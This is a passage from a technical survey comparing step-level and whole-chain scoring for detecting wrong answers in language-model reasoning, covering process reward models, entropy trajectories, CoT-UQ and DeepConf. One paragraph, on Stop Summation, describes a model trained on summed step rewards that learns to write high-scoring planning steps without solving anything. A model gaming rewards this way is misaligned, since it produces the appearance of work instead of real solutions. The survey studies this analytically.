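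The minimum scores the chain by its weakest step alone. With the conditional scores in the chain rule, it is never lower than the product, because multiplying by the other scores cannot raise the result. The two are close when nearly all the uncertainty is in one step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Lightman and colleagues found little difference between them in practice.

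### Matching the rule to the score

The best way to combine step scores depends on what they measure. Multiplying them is correct if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right. Some scorers estimate the probability that the chain contains no error up to that point. For the pen chain, those scores would be 0.98, 0.95, 0.52 and 0.50. The last score is already the probability that the whole chain is correct. Multiplying all four gives 0.24, which is too low because it counts the doubt about step 3 twice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains this kind of prefix scorer but still multiplies the scores when choosing among solutions.

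Scorers trained on rollouts estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Suppose a sound five-step solution to a hard problem scores 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after successive steps. Taking the minimum (0.4) or the product (0.13) penalises the solution for the problem's initial difficulty, while taking the last score (1.0) does not.

The evidence mostly fits this account. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked much better than the product or minimum for several rollout-trained scorers, and that the opposite held for scorers trained on labels from people or a model judge. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) likewise found that the last score did poorly with a scorer trained on human labels and much better with one trained on rollout labels. The choice can make little difference. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, whose scorer learns without correctness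 labels, the last score and the product gave average accuracies within one percentage point of each other for each of three models.

A process reward model (PRM) used only for its last score does the same job as an outcome reward model (ORM). In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), a PRM used this way still beat an ORM. The paper suggests that training on steps may improve what the scorer learns about reasoning, even if the earlier step scores are never used.

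### False alarms grow with length

Flagging a chain when its minimum falls below a threshold is the same as flagging it when any step does. Every extra step is another chance of a false alarm. If the rule wrongly flags each sound step with probability $f$, independently of the others, it flags a sound chain of $T$ steps with probability

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, the rule flags 23% of sound chains with 5 steps, 49% with 13 and over 99% with 100. A system can flag fewer sound chains by using a stricter threshold, but it will then miss more errors. The last column of the table shows this loss in detection for a hypothetical scorer. Its scores for sound and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width, two standard deviations apart, which gives a step-level AUROC of 0.92. At the 5% rate, it would catch 64% of wrong steps.

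| Steps in the chain | Sound chains flagged at 5% per step | Per-step rate that keeps this at 10% | Wrong steps caught at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.1% | 49% |
| 13 | 49% | 0.8% | 34% |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.1% | 14% |

This scorer is good compared with the signals described so far. A threshold chosen on short chains will produce too many alarms on long ones, so the threshold should depend on chain length.

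In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. Suppose 10% of chains use a certain notation, and a scorer wrongly flags half of the sound steps in those chains but none in the others. It still flags 5% of sound steps overall. But it flags only about 10% of sound 13-step chains, rather than the 49% expected under independence, because the false alarms are concentrated in the same chains. In the extreme case, where all the steps in a chain raise false alarms together or not at all, the chain-level rate stays at 5% for any length.

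Dependence can also raise the chain-level false-alarm rate. If no two false alarms fell on the same chain, the rule would flag 65% of sound 13-step chains. Dividing the acceptable chain-level rate by the number of steps keeps false alarms within that limit under any form of dependence. For a limit of 10%, this gives 0.77% per step at 13 steps and 0.10% at 100, only slightly stricter than the rates in the table.

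### When one bad step is enough

Using the minimum step score assumes that a chain is only as good as its weakest link, so it is right if and only if every step is right. This weakest-link assumption is true by definition if "right" means that the whole argument is sound, but it can fail if "right" means that the answer is correct, as the recovered and lucky versions of the pen chain show. Under this rule, even a perfect step scorer would flag 16% of the right answers among the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected. The problem is probably worse in long traces, where most wrong steps never feed into the answer.

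*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the assumption to train a step scorer without step labels. Its method, LCA, labels each training solution only by whether it reached the right answer. For every prefix, the scorer outputs a probability $p_t$ that an error has already occurred. A formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the chain, and training adjusts the scorer until that prediction matches the known outcome.

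The obvious formula is the maximum, because a chain is faulty if any prefix is. It failed in early experiments. The last prefix contains the whole chain, so the scorer learned to judge only that one and gave nearly zero to all the others. It had become an ORM. LCA uses a softer formula that gives every prefix some weight:

$$\hat p=\frac{\sum_t p_t\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\sum_t \exp(p_t/\alpha)}$$

The result is close to the maximum when $\alpha$ is small and close to the mean when $\alpha$ is large. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.48. The formula gives 0.85 with $\alpha=0.2$ and 0.61 with $\alpha=1$.

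The researchers trained LCA and several rival methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model. LCA had the highest average F1 on ProcessBench at 40.2, compared with 38.1 for the next method and 27.8 for standard rollout labels. Its lead came from the two easier sets. On olympiad problems, a method that ranks steps by their estimated chance of success did better. The researchers chose $\alpha$ on one of the four test sets, which slightly favours LCA. LCA's score is well below the 56.5 that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reached with human step labels.

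A cleaner test used 30,000 human-labelled solutions from PRM800K, half of which contained errors. The researchers reduced the labels to one per solution, marking whether it contained an error, and trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer on them. It scored 64.3, close to the result from training on the full step labels. On questions from 14 subjects, including law and physics, the same approach scored 46.0, compared with 49.5 for full step labels. A scorer can therefore learn to find errors fairly well from chain labels, provided the labels reflect whether the reasoning is correct and not just the answer.

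Labels based on answers break that condition whenever a flawed chain gets the right result. To measure the effect, the researchers replaced some of the sound training chains with faulty ones that they still labelled correct:

| Sound chains replaced | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on ProcessBench | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 62.0 |

Most of the loss appears at 5%, and the scores hardly change after that. But the test stops at 20%, and the real rate can be much higher. In ProcessBench, about half of the Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer contain an error. For chains that correct themselves, the paper proposes removing the retracted parts and scoring the rest, but does not test this.

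The weakest-link assumption also matters when step scores are used as rewards to train the model that writes the solutions. Reinforcement learning usually adds up future rewards, so a model can gain by writing more of whatever scores well. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three opening steps of planning, which score well, and six steps of working, some of them wrong. Summing the rewards makes the planning more likely and the faulty working less likely. The model learns to plan without solving anything, and training collapses.

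Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a soft minimum, which puts the most weight on the lowest reward. The value of a step is then roughly the lowest reward from that step onward, and steps after the worst one get almost no weight. With this change, training on step rewards reached about the same performance as training on checked answers in 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems gave their best model.

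### Using steps to improve one chain score

Some methods look at steps only to produce a better score for the whole answer. They don't aim to show where an error is. The simplest is a weighted average. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, have the model write numbered steps, pick out the keywords in each and rate their importance to the answer from 1 to 10. If keyword $j$ in step $i$ has probability $p_{ij}$ and importance $t_{ij}$, the confidence is

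$$c=\frac{\sum_{i,j}t_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}t_{ij}}$$

Suppose the keywords in the pen chain are 48, 144, 34 and 110. Their probabilities are the four step scores, and their importance ratings are 5, 6, 9 and 10. The confidence is 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the plain mean. The doubtful discount counts for more than it does in the plain mean, but the other numbers still pull the average up.

Zhang and Zhang tested two Llama models on five sets of arithmetic and multi-step factual questions. Adding CoT-UQ to existing confidence scores raised AUROC by 5.9 points on average. The largest gain, from 0.51 to 0.68, came on factual questions where the original score was the lowest token probability. For Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, the AUROC of that same score rose from 0.55 to 0.63. Even with these gains, no version got above 0.70.

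CoT-UQ can also give the steps or keywords to the model when asking whether its answer is true. Keywords helped with factual questions, but whole steps worked better for arithmetic, where a keyword may be a single digit that means little without context. On GSM8K, including the steps raised the AUROC of Llama 3.1-8B from 0.48 to 0.53, still close to chance.

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, want to keep confident later steps from hiding doubt about earlier ones. For each step, they average the probabilities of the tokens most closely linked to the previous step by attention. They then update a running score:

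$$p_i=\delta q_i+(1-\delta)p_{i-1}$$

Here $q_i$ is the confidence of step $i$, and $\delta$ controls how much the newest step counts. With $\delta=0.4$, the pen chain's running score falls from 0.98 to 0.81 at the step with the wrong discount, then rises to 0.86 after the subtraction.

The method reduces calibration error considerably in three of four tests. The table compares its expected calibration error (ECE) with that of the average token probability. MATH here is a set of questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, and CLadder tests reasoning about cause and effect.

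| Model and dataset | Average token probability | Recurrent Confidence Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 14.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, CLadder | 12.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, MATH | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, CLadder | 11.3% | 11.0% |

In the last row, the attention-tracing method of Li, Qiang and colleagues did better, at 10.1%. Mao and Venkat do not report AUROC, so the results don't show whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones any better. The formula also gives quickly diminishing weight to earlier steps. With $\delta=0.4$, a step ten places before the end has a weight of 0.2%, compared with 5% in a plain mean of twenty steps. This makes the method poorly suited to its stated purpose in long chains.

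A learned rule can use many features of the steps at once. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small network that scores the final conclusion from the model's internal states. A second stage adjusts this score using evidence from the steps, including the mean, minimum, maximum and spread of their scores, and the share of steps that a 24-billion-parameter judge model rates as sound. It gives the step evidence more weight in score ranges where that evidence proved useful on held-out data.

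The paper reports an average relative gain of 3.1% in AUROC, which matches the comparison with an uncertainty head, the kind of network that Ni and colleagues used for steps. The average gain over the best competing method on each dataset is 1.8%. The comparison also appears to use the first-stage score, before the step evidence is added.

The next table shows the effect of the step evidence more clearly by comparing the full method with a standard calibration that adjusts only the chain score. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

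| Dataset | ECE: chain only | ECE: with steps | Brier: chain only | Brier: with steps | Who marks the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.157 | 0.049 | Judge |
| MuSiQue | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.224 | 0.159 | Judge |
| StrategyQA | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.109 | Answer key |
| bAbI | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.197 | 0.148 | Judge |

The Brier score improves a lot on three datasets and hardly at all on StrategyQA. On those three, the same judge model assesses the steps and marks the final answers, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge agreeing with itself. Yu and colleagues checked its verdicts against two larger judges and found at least 91% agreement, which makes gross errors unlikely but does not rule out errors that all three judges share. StrategyQA also had less room for improvement because most of its answers were right. The judge must run on every new chain,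 which takes far longer than the few milliseconds the paper reports for its small networks.

*GUT* combines steps from several chains. It samples nine solutions to a question and merges two steps if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other, which produces a graph of the routes the model might take. In the best-performing version, each step passes its uncertainty on to the steps that follow it, and the total at the end is the score. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K and 0.80 on MATH-500. The CoT-UQ variants in the same test reached at most 0.57 and 0.63.

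Many of the 45 rival methods scored far below chance, which weakens the comparison because it suggests that some had their signs reversed. The lowest AUROC on GSM8K was 0.25, and reversing that score would raise it to 0.75, but GUT would still be ahead. In GUT's best version, merging equivalent steps mattered more than the uncertainty of the steps, so much of its strength comes from measuring agreement among samples. Its score also applies to the question rather than to any of the nine chains, so it can indicate that the model is unsure but not which chain to reject.

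## Detecting wrong answers: the direct comparisons

Step scores are worth combining only if they catch wrong answers that a single score for the chain would miss. The most direct test is to have the same scorer rate each chain once as a whole and once step by step. Mavi and colleagues did this with seven scorers, using the lowest step score as the chain's step-by-step score.

The responses came from an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned for two tasks. On GSM8K, the model wrote one formula at a time and sent it to a calculator, taking 5.1 steps on average. On CoQA, it answered the linked questions described earlier, about 13 per conversation. GPT-5 labelled the responses by comparing them with reference answers. The researchers checked a sample of 100 from each set and found more than 96% of the labels correct. A response counted as wrong if any of its steps was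 wrong.

### The same scorer, run both ways

The table gives each scorer's AUROC for telling right responses from wrong ones. The first scorer is a Llama model fine-tuned on labelled responses, and the second is a small trained network that reads the model's last hidden layer. Self-certainty needs no training and measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution. The reward model was trained on pairs of right and wrong responses.

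| Scorer | GSM8K: whole | GSM8K: steps | CoQA: whole | CoQA: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Network on hidden layer | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |
| Llama, prompted as judge | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as judge | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
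| Reward model | 0.450 | not tested | 0.381 | 0.493 |

On CoQA, every scorer did better when it rated each answer separately than when it rated the whole conversation. To catch 90% of the faulty conversations, the fine-tuned scorer had to flag 73% of the entirely correct ones when it rated whole conversations, but only 17% when it rated single answers. With only 16.1% of the conversations entirely correct, about 61% of those that pass the step-level check would be correct, compared with 34% for the whole-conversation check.

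On GSM8K, three scorers improved, one barely changed, and two got much worse. Self-certainty fell below chance. Mavi and colleagues blame the calculator, whose output changes the text at each step and distorts the model's probabilities. Reversing the self-certainty score would raise its result to 0.605, still below the 0.649 it reached on whole solutions.

GPT-4.1-mini had the highest AUROC on GSM8K when it scored whole solutions, but when it scored step by step, it could catch at most 48% of the faulty solutions without flagging every solution. This is because even the lowest step score was tied at the top of its range in the other 52%. As in the pen example, a judge that has read only part of a solution can't check the finished answer against the question.

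Even on whole solutions, GPT-4.1-mini could catch at most 81% of the errors this way. The fine-tuned scorer had a lower AUROC there, but it could catch 90% of the errors while also flagging 44% of the sound solutions. A system that must catch nearly all errors would therefore do better with the fine-tuned scorer.

The paper's formula for combining step scores has a mistake. It defines $p$ as the probability of an error, then sets $p=\min_i p_i$ and flags the chain if $p$ is too high. If the error probabilities for the pen chain are 0.02, 0.03, 0.45 and 0.05, the formula gives 0.02, the score of the safest step. It should take the maximum, 0.45. The minimum is correct if the scores measure confidence, and the experiments probably used it that way, since the formula as written would be unlikely to produce an AUROC of 0.952.

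### Why the conversations favour step scores

A CoQA conversation is closer to 13 short tests than to one chain of reasoning. The conversation counts as wrong if any answer is wrong, and a later answer can't make up for an earlier mistake. The weakest-link assumption therefore holds by definition, and taking the minimum matches how the researchers labelled the data.

Step scores also benefit from differences in conversation length. If errors were independent, a model with this accuracy on individual answers would get every answer right in 35% of 5-question conversations, but in less than 2% of 20-question ones. The lowest step score also tends to fall as conversations get longer, so it can help detect conversations with wrong answers by picking out the long ones, even if the individual scores carry little information. Mavi and colleagues did not test the number of questions as a score, so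 we don't know how much of the gain comes from length.

The trained scorers also had more labels to learn from when they worked step by step. Each conversation supplies about 13 labels for step-by-step scoring but only one for whole-conversation scoring. That one label is "wrong" for 84% of conversations, and it doesn't show whether a conversation contains one error or ten. The extra labels could explain much of the fine-tuned scorer's gain, but not self-certainty's improvement from 0.523 to 0.849, because self-certainty isn't trained.

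The step scorers were trained on responses that each followed a history of correct answers, but in use the history can contain the model's own mistakes. This mismatch should do little harm here, because the first error in any conversation follows a correct history, and catching that one error is enough to flag the conversation.

### Right answers with wrong steps

GSM8K responses can also be judged right or wrong by the final answer alone. In 60 of 879 test cases, the model reached the right answer through at least one flawed step. In one case, it assumed that Mico and Marco were 5 and 15 years old, although the problem never gives their ages. Only the sum of the ages mattered, so the answer was still right.

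When Mavi and colleagues scored the same responses against the final answer instead of the steps, the fine-tuned scorer's advantage from working step by step almost disappeared (AUROC 0.872, against 0.869 for whole solutions). With 879 cases, that difference is well within chance. GPT-4.1-mini did even better on whole solutions than before, at 0.895 against 0.662. Step scoring still gave the fine-tuned scorer a lower false-positive rate at 90% recall (37% against 44%), but about twice the calibration error (0.144 against 0.075).

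For someone who cares about the reasoning, the 60 cases are errors worth catching. The fine-tuned scorer flagged 60% of them when scoring step by step and 37% when scoring the whole solution. The prompted Llama flagged 40% and 13%. GPT-4.1-mini again did better on the whole solution, flagging 50% compared with 30% step by step. These figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the false-alarm rates at the same thresholds, and a scorer that flags more solutions of every kind will also catch more of these.

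Mavi and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned scorer on private questions about clinical notes, where it reached an AUROC of 0.940 when scoring step by step. This shows that step scoring can work on that data, but they give no whole-response figure to show whether it works better.

### Judges for whole proofs

Proofs test judges differently, because a correct final answer is not enough. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) first used a single judge to assess both the answer and the soundness of the steps, but its verdicts agreed poorly with human labels on 80 solutions. The paper then used one judge for the final answer and four for the steps, which together reached an F1 of 0.93.

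The five new step judges differ in the kind of flaw each checks for, not in which step they read. The gain could therefore come from narrower instructions or from using five judges instead of one, rather than from dividing the proof into steps. So this result may not contradict the GPT-4.1-mini result, although it looks like the opposite.

A system can also check the whole proof first and move to smaller parts only if it finds no error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks the complete proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops checking a proof once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. The first check rejects proofs with obvious errors, so only the remaining proofs need a closer reading. In the paper, this was more efficient than the other variants and had a higher performance ceiling.

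### Watching the answer settle

Instead of rating each step, a program can measure how settled the final answer is after it. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao cuts the chain after every step, samples five short continuations from each cut and computes the entropy of their answers, treating each answer's share of the five as its probability. A chain passes if the entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. Suppose the pen chain produces these samples:

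| After step | Sampled answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (48 pens) | 108, 108, 108, 110, 144 | 0.95 |
| 2 (144 dollars) | 108, 108, 108, 108, 110 | 0.50 |
| 3 (discount of 34) | 110, 110, 110, 108, 108 | 0.67 |
| 4 (110 dollars) | 110, 110, 110, 110, 110 | 0.00 |

The chain fails because the entropy rises at step 3, where the discount is wrong. But if all five continuations had kept the wrong discount, the entropy would have dropped to zero and the chain would have passed.

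With Qwen2.5-7B on the full GSM8K test set, chains that passed were right 93.2% of the time and chains that failed 81.7%, a gap of 11.5 points. On MATH-500, the gap was 33.3 points. An earlier run on 300 GSM8K problems gave a gap of 21.9 points, but three more runs with different random seeds gave only 5.2 to 13.8. In the 300-problem run, the fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict correctness, and Zhao concluded that the shape of the trajectory matters rather than the size of the fall.

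Zhao also compared the test with agreement among whole chains. Each method answered the 73.7% of problems it was most confident about. The entropy test got 68.8% of its answers right, while majority voting over three chains got 70.6%. Voting used 831 tokens per problem, compared with an estimated 1,500 for the entropy test.

Voting gave better answers with less compute, but part of its lead comes from its higher accuracy before any problems were dropped, which was 66.0% over all 300 problems, against 63.0% for single chains. Dropping the doubtful problems raised accuracy by 4.6 points for voting and 5.8 for the entropy test. On this evidence, the two methods are about equally good at detecting wrong answers.

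### The preregistered reproduction

Cochran published an analysis plan, then repeated the test on both full datasets with four models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main model, chains that passed were more accurate by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500. The gap was also clearly above zero in all four tests of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The repeat used a different step-splitting rule, whose defects affected some models more than others, and a higher sampling temperature for the original chain.

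A 600-token limit cut off 36% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains. Cochran reran that test with a 1,280-token limit, which cut off only 3.2%. The gap was still 25.4 points, so the limit doesn't explain the result.

A gap in accuracy between chains that pass a test and chains that fail it can make the test look like a better detector than it is. Only 14.6% of Qwen's MATH-500 chains passed, and 74% of those were right, compared with half of all chains. The test therefore rejected almost four in five right answers, and its AUROC was 0.569. With a DeepSeek reasoning model, 17 of 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of 500 MATH-500 chains passed, too few for the test to be useful as a filter.

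Counting the entropy rises in a chain is more informative than checking whether there are any. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy fell from 88.8% for chains with no rises to 84.2% with one, 69.9% with two and 47.1% with three or more. The count was related to correctness for every model on both datasets. The table compares the count with the pass-or-fail test and with the entropy after the last step alone.

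| Model and dataset | Pass or fail | Number of rises | Entropy after last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
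| DeepSeek reasoning model, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The entropy after the last step had a higher AUROC than the pass-or-fail test in all eight cases. A test with only two outcomes is at a disadvantage on AUROC because it can't rank the chains within each group, but the last-step entropy also had a higher AUROC than the number of rises in seven cases. The last-step entropy is in effect a whole-chain score, and for a chain with eight steps it needs only five continuations instead of the 45 needed for the full trajectory.

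The comparison has a flaw that favours the last-step entropy. Cochran counted a problem as right if the majority of the five final samples gave the right answer, then computed the entropy from the same five samples. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, 108, and a 40% chance of answering 110. The majority answer will be right 88% of the time when all five samples agree, 77% of the time when they split four to one, and 60% of the time when they split three to two. Low entropy seems to predict a right answer, although the model's uncertainty is the same in every case.

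To measure the effect, Cochran reran 100 MATH-500 problems and graded each one by the original chain's answer. The AUROC of the last-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while that of the number of rises stayed at 0.660. Most of the last-step entropy's lead disappeared, and with 100 problems the rest could be chance. The last-step entropy may be no better than the trajectory, but it appears to do at least as well with a fraction of the samples.

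Two of Zhao's other findings also held up only partly in the reproduction. The total fall in entropy was again unrelated to correctness for Qwen on GSM8K (a rank correlation of −0.02), but it was clearly related on MATH-500 (0.41). Zhao had also found that the first two changes in entropy gave about three quarters of the full accuracy gap, which would let a system stop bad chains early. For Qwen, Cochran found that these two changes gave half of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500.

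### Reading answer probabilities instead of sampling

Multiple-choice questions allow a version of the same idea that needs less computation. *STEP* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds the words "Final Answer:" after each step and reads the probability of each option, which takes one forward pass and no sampling. The score is the probability of the model's final choice, averaged over all steps. A variant gives later steps more weight.

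On four question sets and two models, the weighted version had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.92. The entropy, perplexity and highest token probability of the whole response reached only 0.48 to 0.59 on the same chains. These whole-response scores also vary with wording, so a closer comparison would use only the option probabilities after the last step.

The weighting experiment comes close to that comparison. At the high setting of $\beta=10$ in the paper's formula, the last step of a five-step chain gets 86% of the weight. With Llama-3-8B, the AUROC had levelled off by then and did not fall. Giving all steps equal weight scored at most 0.8 percentage points below the recommended version across the eight tests. The gain over the whole-response scores may therefore come mainly from asking about the answer, and only slightly from following it through the chain.

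### Profiles of uncertainty

In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) treat uncertainty as a curve over the chain's tokens instead of dividing the chain into steps. They measure three kinds of uncertainty, including entropy, about both the next token and the eventual answer, which gives six curves. They take five features from each curve: its averages over the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how well that line fits. They then train a simple classifier to predict from these 30 numbers whether the answer is right.

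The profiles' highest AUROC was 0.807, for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. Self-certainty, averaged over the same chains, scored 0.689. The gain over self-certainty was largest for Llama-3.1-8B (0.783 against 0.491), but there was none for Qwen3 (0.727 against 0.728). On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the profiles scored 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 for Qwen2.5, below self-certainty's 0.565.

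The profile classifier learns from examples with known answers, while self-certainty uses no training, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of the curve from the benefit of the labels. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on one average per chain. Most of the result needs only one of the six curves. Five features of next-token entropy reached 0.788 for Qwen2.5, without the compute-heavy gradient calculations that some of the other curves require.

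Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens, and suggest that a system could detect errors early. But GSM8K chains are often shorter than that. In Zhao's runs, chains from a larger Qwen2.5 model averaged 235 tokens, so for some models the first 300 tokens may cover most chains in full.

The paper also claims an improvement over another method, with 0.783 against 0.702 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. The lower figure comes from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, in which Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a map of the model's internal computation. Their classifier separates right steps from wrong steps, while the profiles separate chains with right answers from chains with wrong ones, so the difference between the two figures does not show an improvement.

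### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Step-level and whole-chain uncertainty should be tested against the same labels. If a chain is labeled wrong whenever any step is wrong, step-level scoring has an advantage that may disappear when only the final answer is judged. The labels must also be independent of the scores, which rules out computing both from the same samples. Because longer chains are more often wrong, a comparison should also report how well length alone predicts errors.

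Both scorers should also get the same supervision. A whole-chain scorer can learn from step labels if it is trained to predict how many steps are wrong or which step is wrong first. If it then matches the step scorer, the step scorer's advantage came from the labels, not from scoring the steps separately.

Compute is harder to equalise. A judge that rereads the chain so far from the start after each of $T$ equal steps processes $(T+1)/2$ times as much text as a judge that reads the whole chain once (three times as much for 5 steps, seven times for 13). The whole-chain judge should get the same amount of compute, for example by reading the chain several times and averaging its verdicts. A trained scorer can avoid most of the extra compute by producing all its step scores in one pass.

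The table applies these conditions to the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Same labels? | Same supervision? | Same compute? | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama: steps or whole | Yes | No, more labels for steps | No, more for steps | Steps, except a tie on final answers |
| GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K: steps or whole | Yes | Yes, no training | No, more for steps | Whole |
| Entropy rises or last-step entropy | Yes, but they share samples with the last-step entropy | Yes, no training | No, more for rises | Last step, in seven of eight cases |
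| Option probabilities or whole-response entropy | Yes | Yes, no training | Nearly | Option probabilities |
| Uncertainty profiles or self-certainty | Yes | No, only profiles have training | No, more for profiles | Profiles, in most cases |

GPT-4.1-mini did better when it judged whole solutions, even though it made about a fifth as many judgements that way. Extra compute therefore can't explain the result, so the comparison is informative despite being unequal.

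One comparison comes close to meeting all three conditions. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) computes several scores from the token probabilities of the same responses, with no training. One score averages confidence within short overlapping windows and uses only the lowest 10% of those averages. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than both self-certainty over the whole response and the average over all windows.

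The benefit of small windows seems modest, though. On MATH problems, Gemma-3-4B had an AUROC of 0.874 with windows of 128 or 256 tokens, and 0.862 with windows of 768. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were at most 0.744 and 0.725. In Cochran's runs, half of the MATH-500 chains were no longer than about 470 tokens, so a window of 768 tokens would often hold the entire solution. Windows of 32 tokens did no better, with AUROCs of 0.832 for Gemma and 0.714 for Qwen.

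## Choosing among sampled answers

A model that fails on one attempt often succeeds on another, but a system has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, sampled 16 chains per question from Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subject areas. A single chain was right 50.3% of the time. At least one of the 16 was right for 85.9% of questions, but majority voting got only 57.5% right, and the best scorer they tested reached 70.0%. The 85.9% is a loose upper bound on what choosing among the chains could achieve, since 16 random guesses among ten options would include the right one 81% of the time.

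A score can influence the choice in several ways. Suppose five chains for the pen problem answer 108, 108, 110, 110 and 110, with scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.30. The table compares four rules for choosing between the answers.

| Rule | Support for 108 | Support for 110 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 2 votes | 3 votes | 110 |
| Weighted voting (add the scores) | 1.70 | 1.65 | 108 |
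| Keep the top three chains, then weighted voting | 1.70 | 0.95 | 108 |
| Best-of-5 (highest single score) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 110 |

Weighting each chain's vote by its score changes the result only if the vote is close or the scores differ a lot. Discarding low-scoring chains before the vote gives the score more influence. Best-of-N selects the highest-scoring chain and so relies on the score entirely, which means one incorrect chain with an inflated score can produce a wrong answer.

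A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones doesn't help choose among answers to the same question, as in the voting example from Taubenfeld and colleagues. A score that works well for detection may therefore not work well for selection.

### DeepConf: confidence over long windows

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, describe DeepConf, a method that chooses among chains using only the model's token probabilities. It needs no training. For each position $i$ in the chain, it computes a token confidence from the $k$ most likely tokens:

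$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

Here $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. Confidence is high when the model strongly favours one token, because the other tokens then have tiny probabilities. Their large negative logarithms dominate the average, which the minus sign makes positive. With $k=3$, probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give a confidence of 2.49, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.12.

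DeepConf then averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, that advances one token at a time. The table defines the main chain scores and applies them to two hypothetical chains of 20,000 tokens. Confidence is 15 throughout both chains, except that it drops to 9 for 2,000 tokens in the middle of the first and for a single 40-token step in the second.

| Score | Definition | Long weak stretch | One weak step |
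|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-chain mean | Average over all tokens | 14.4 | 15.0 |
| Lowest window | Average over the least confident window | 9.1 | 14.9 |
| Bottom 10% | Average of the lowest tenth of the windows | 10.4 | 14.9 |
| Tail | Average over the last 2,048 tokens | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The window scores are good at detecting a long stretch in which the model struggles, but they hardly change in response to one doubtful step, such as the wrong discount in the pen chain. At the step lengths that Belkhiter and colleagues measured, a window of 2,048 tokens would cover more than 50 steps. DeepConf's scores are more local than a whole-chain average but much coarser than a step-level score.

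After scoring every chain, DeepConf keeps the top 10% or 90% and takes a weighted vote among them. In its best-known result, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 91.8% of the time on AIME 2025 with a single chain and 97.0% with majority voting over 512 chains. Keeping the 10% of chains with the highest tail confidence raised accuracy to 99.9%.

### Local and whole-chain confidence under the same filter

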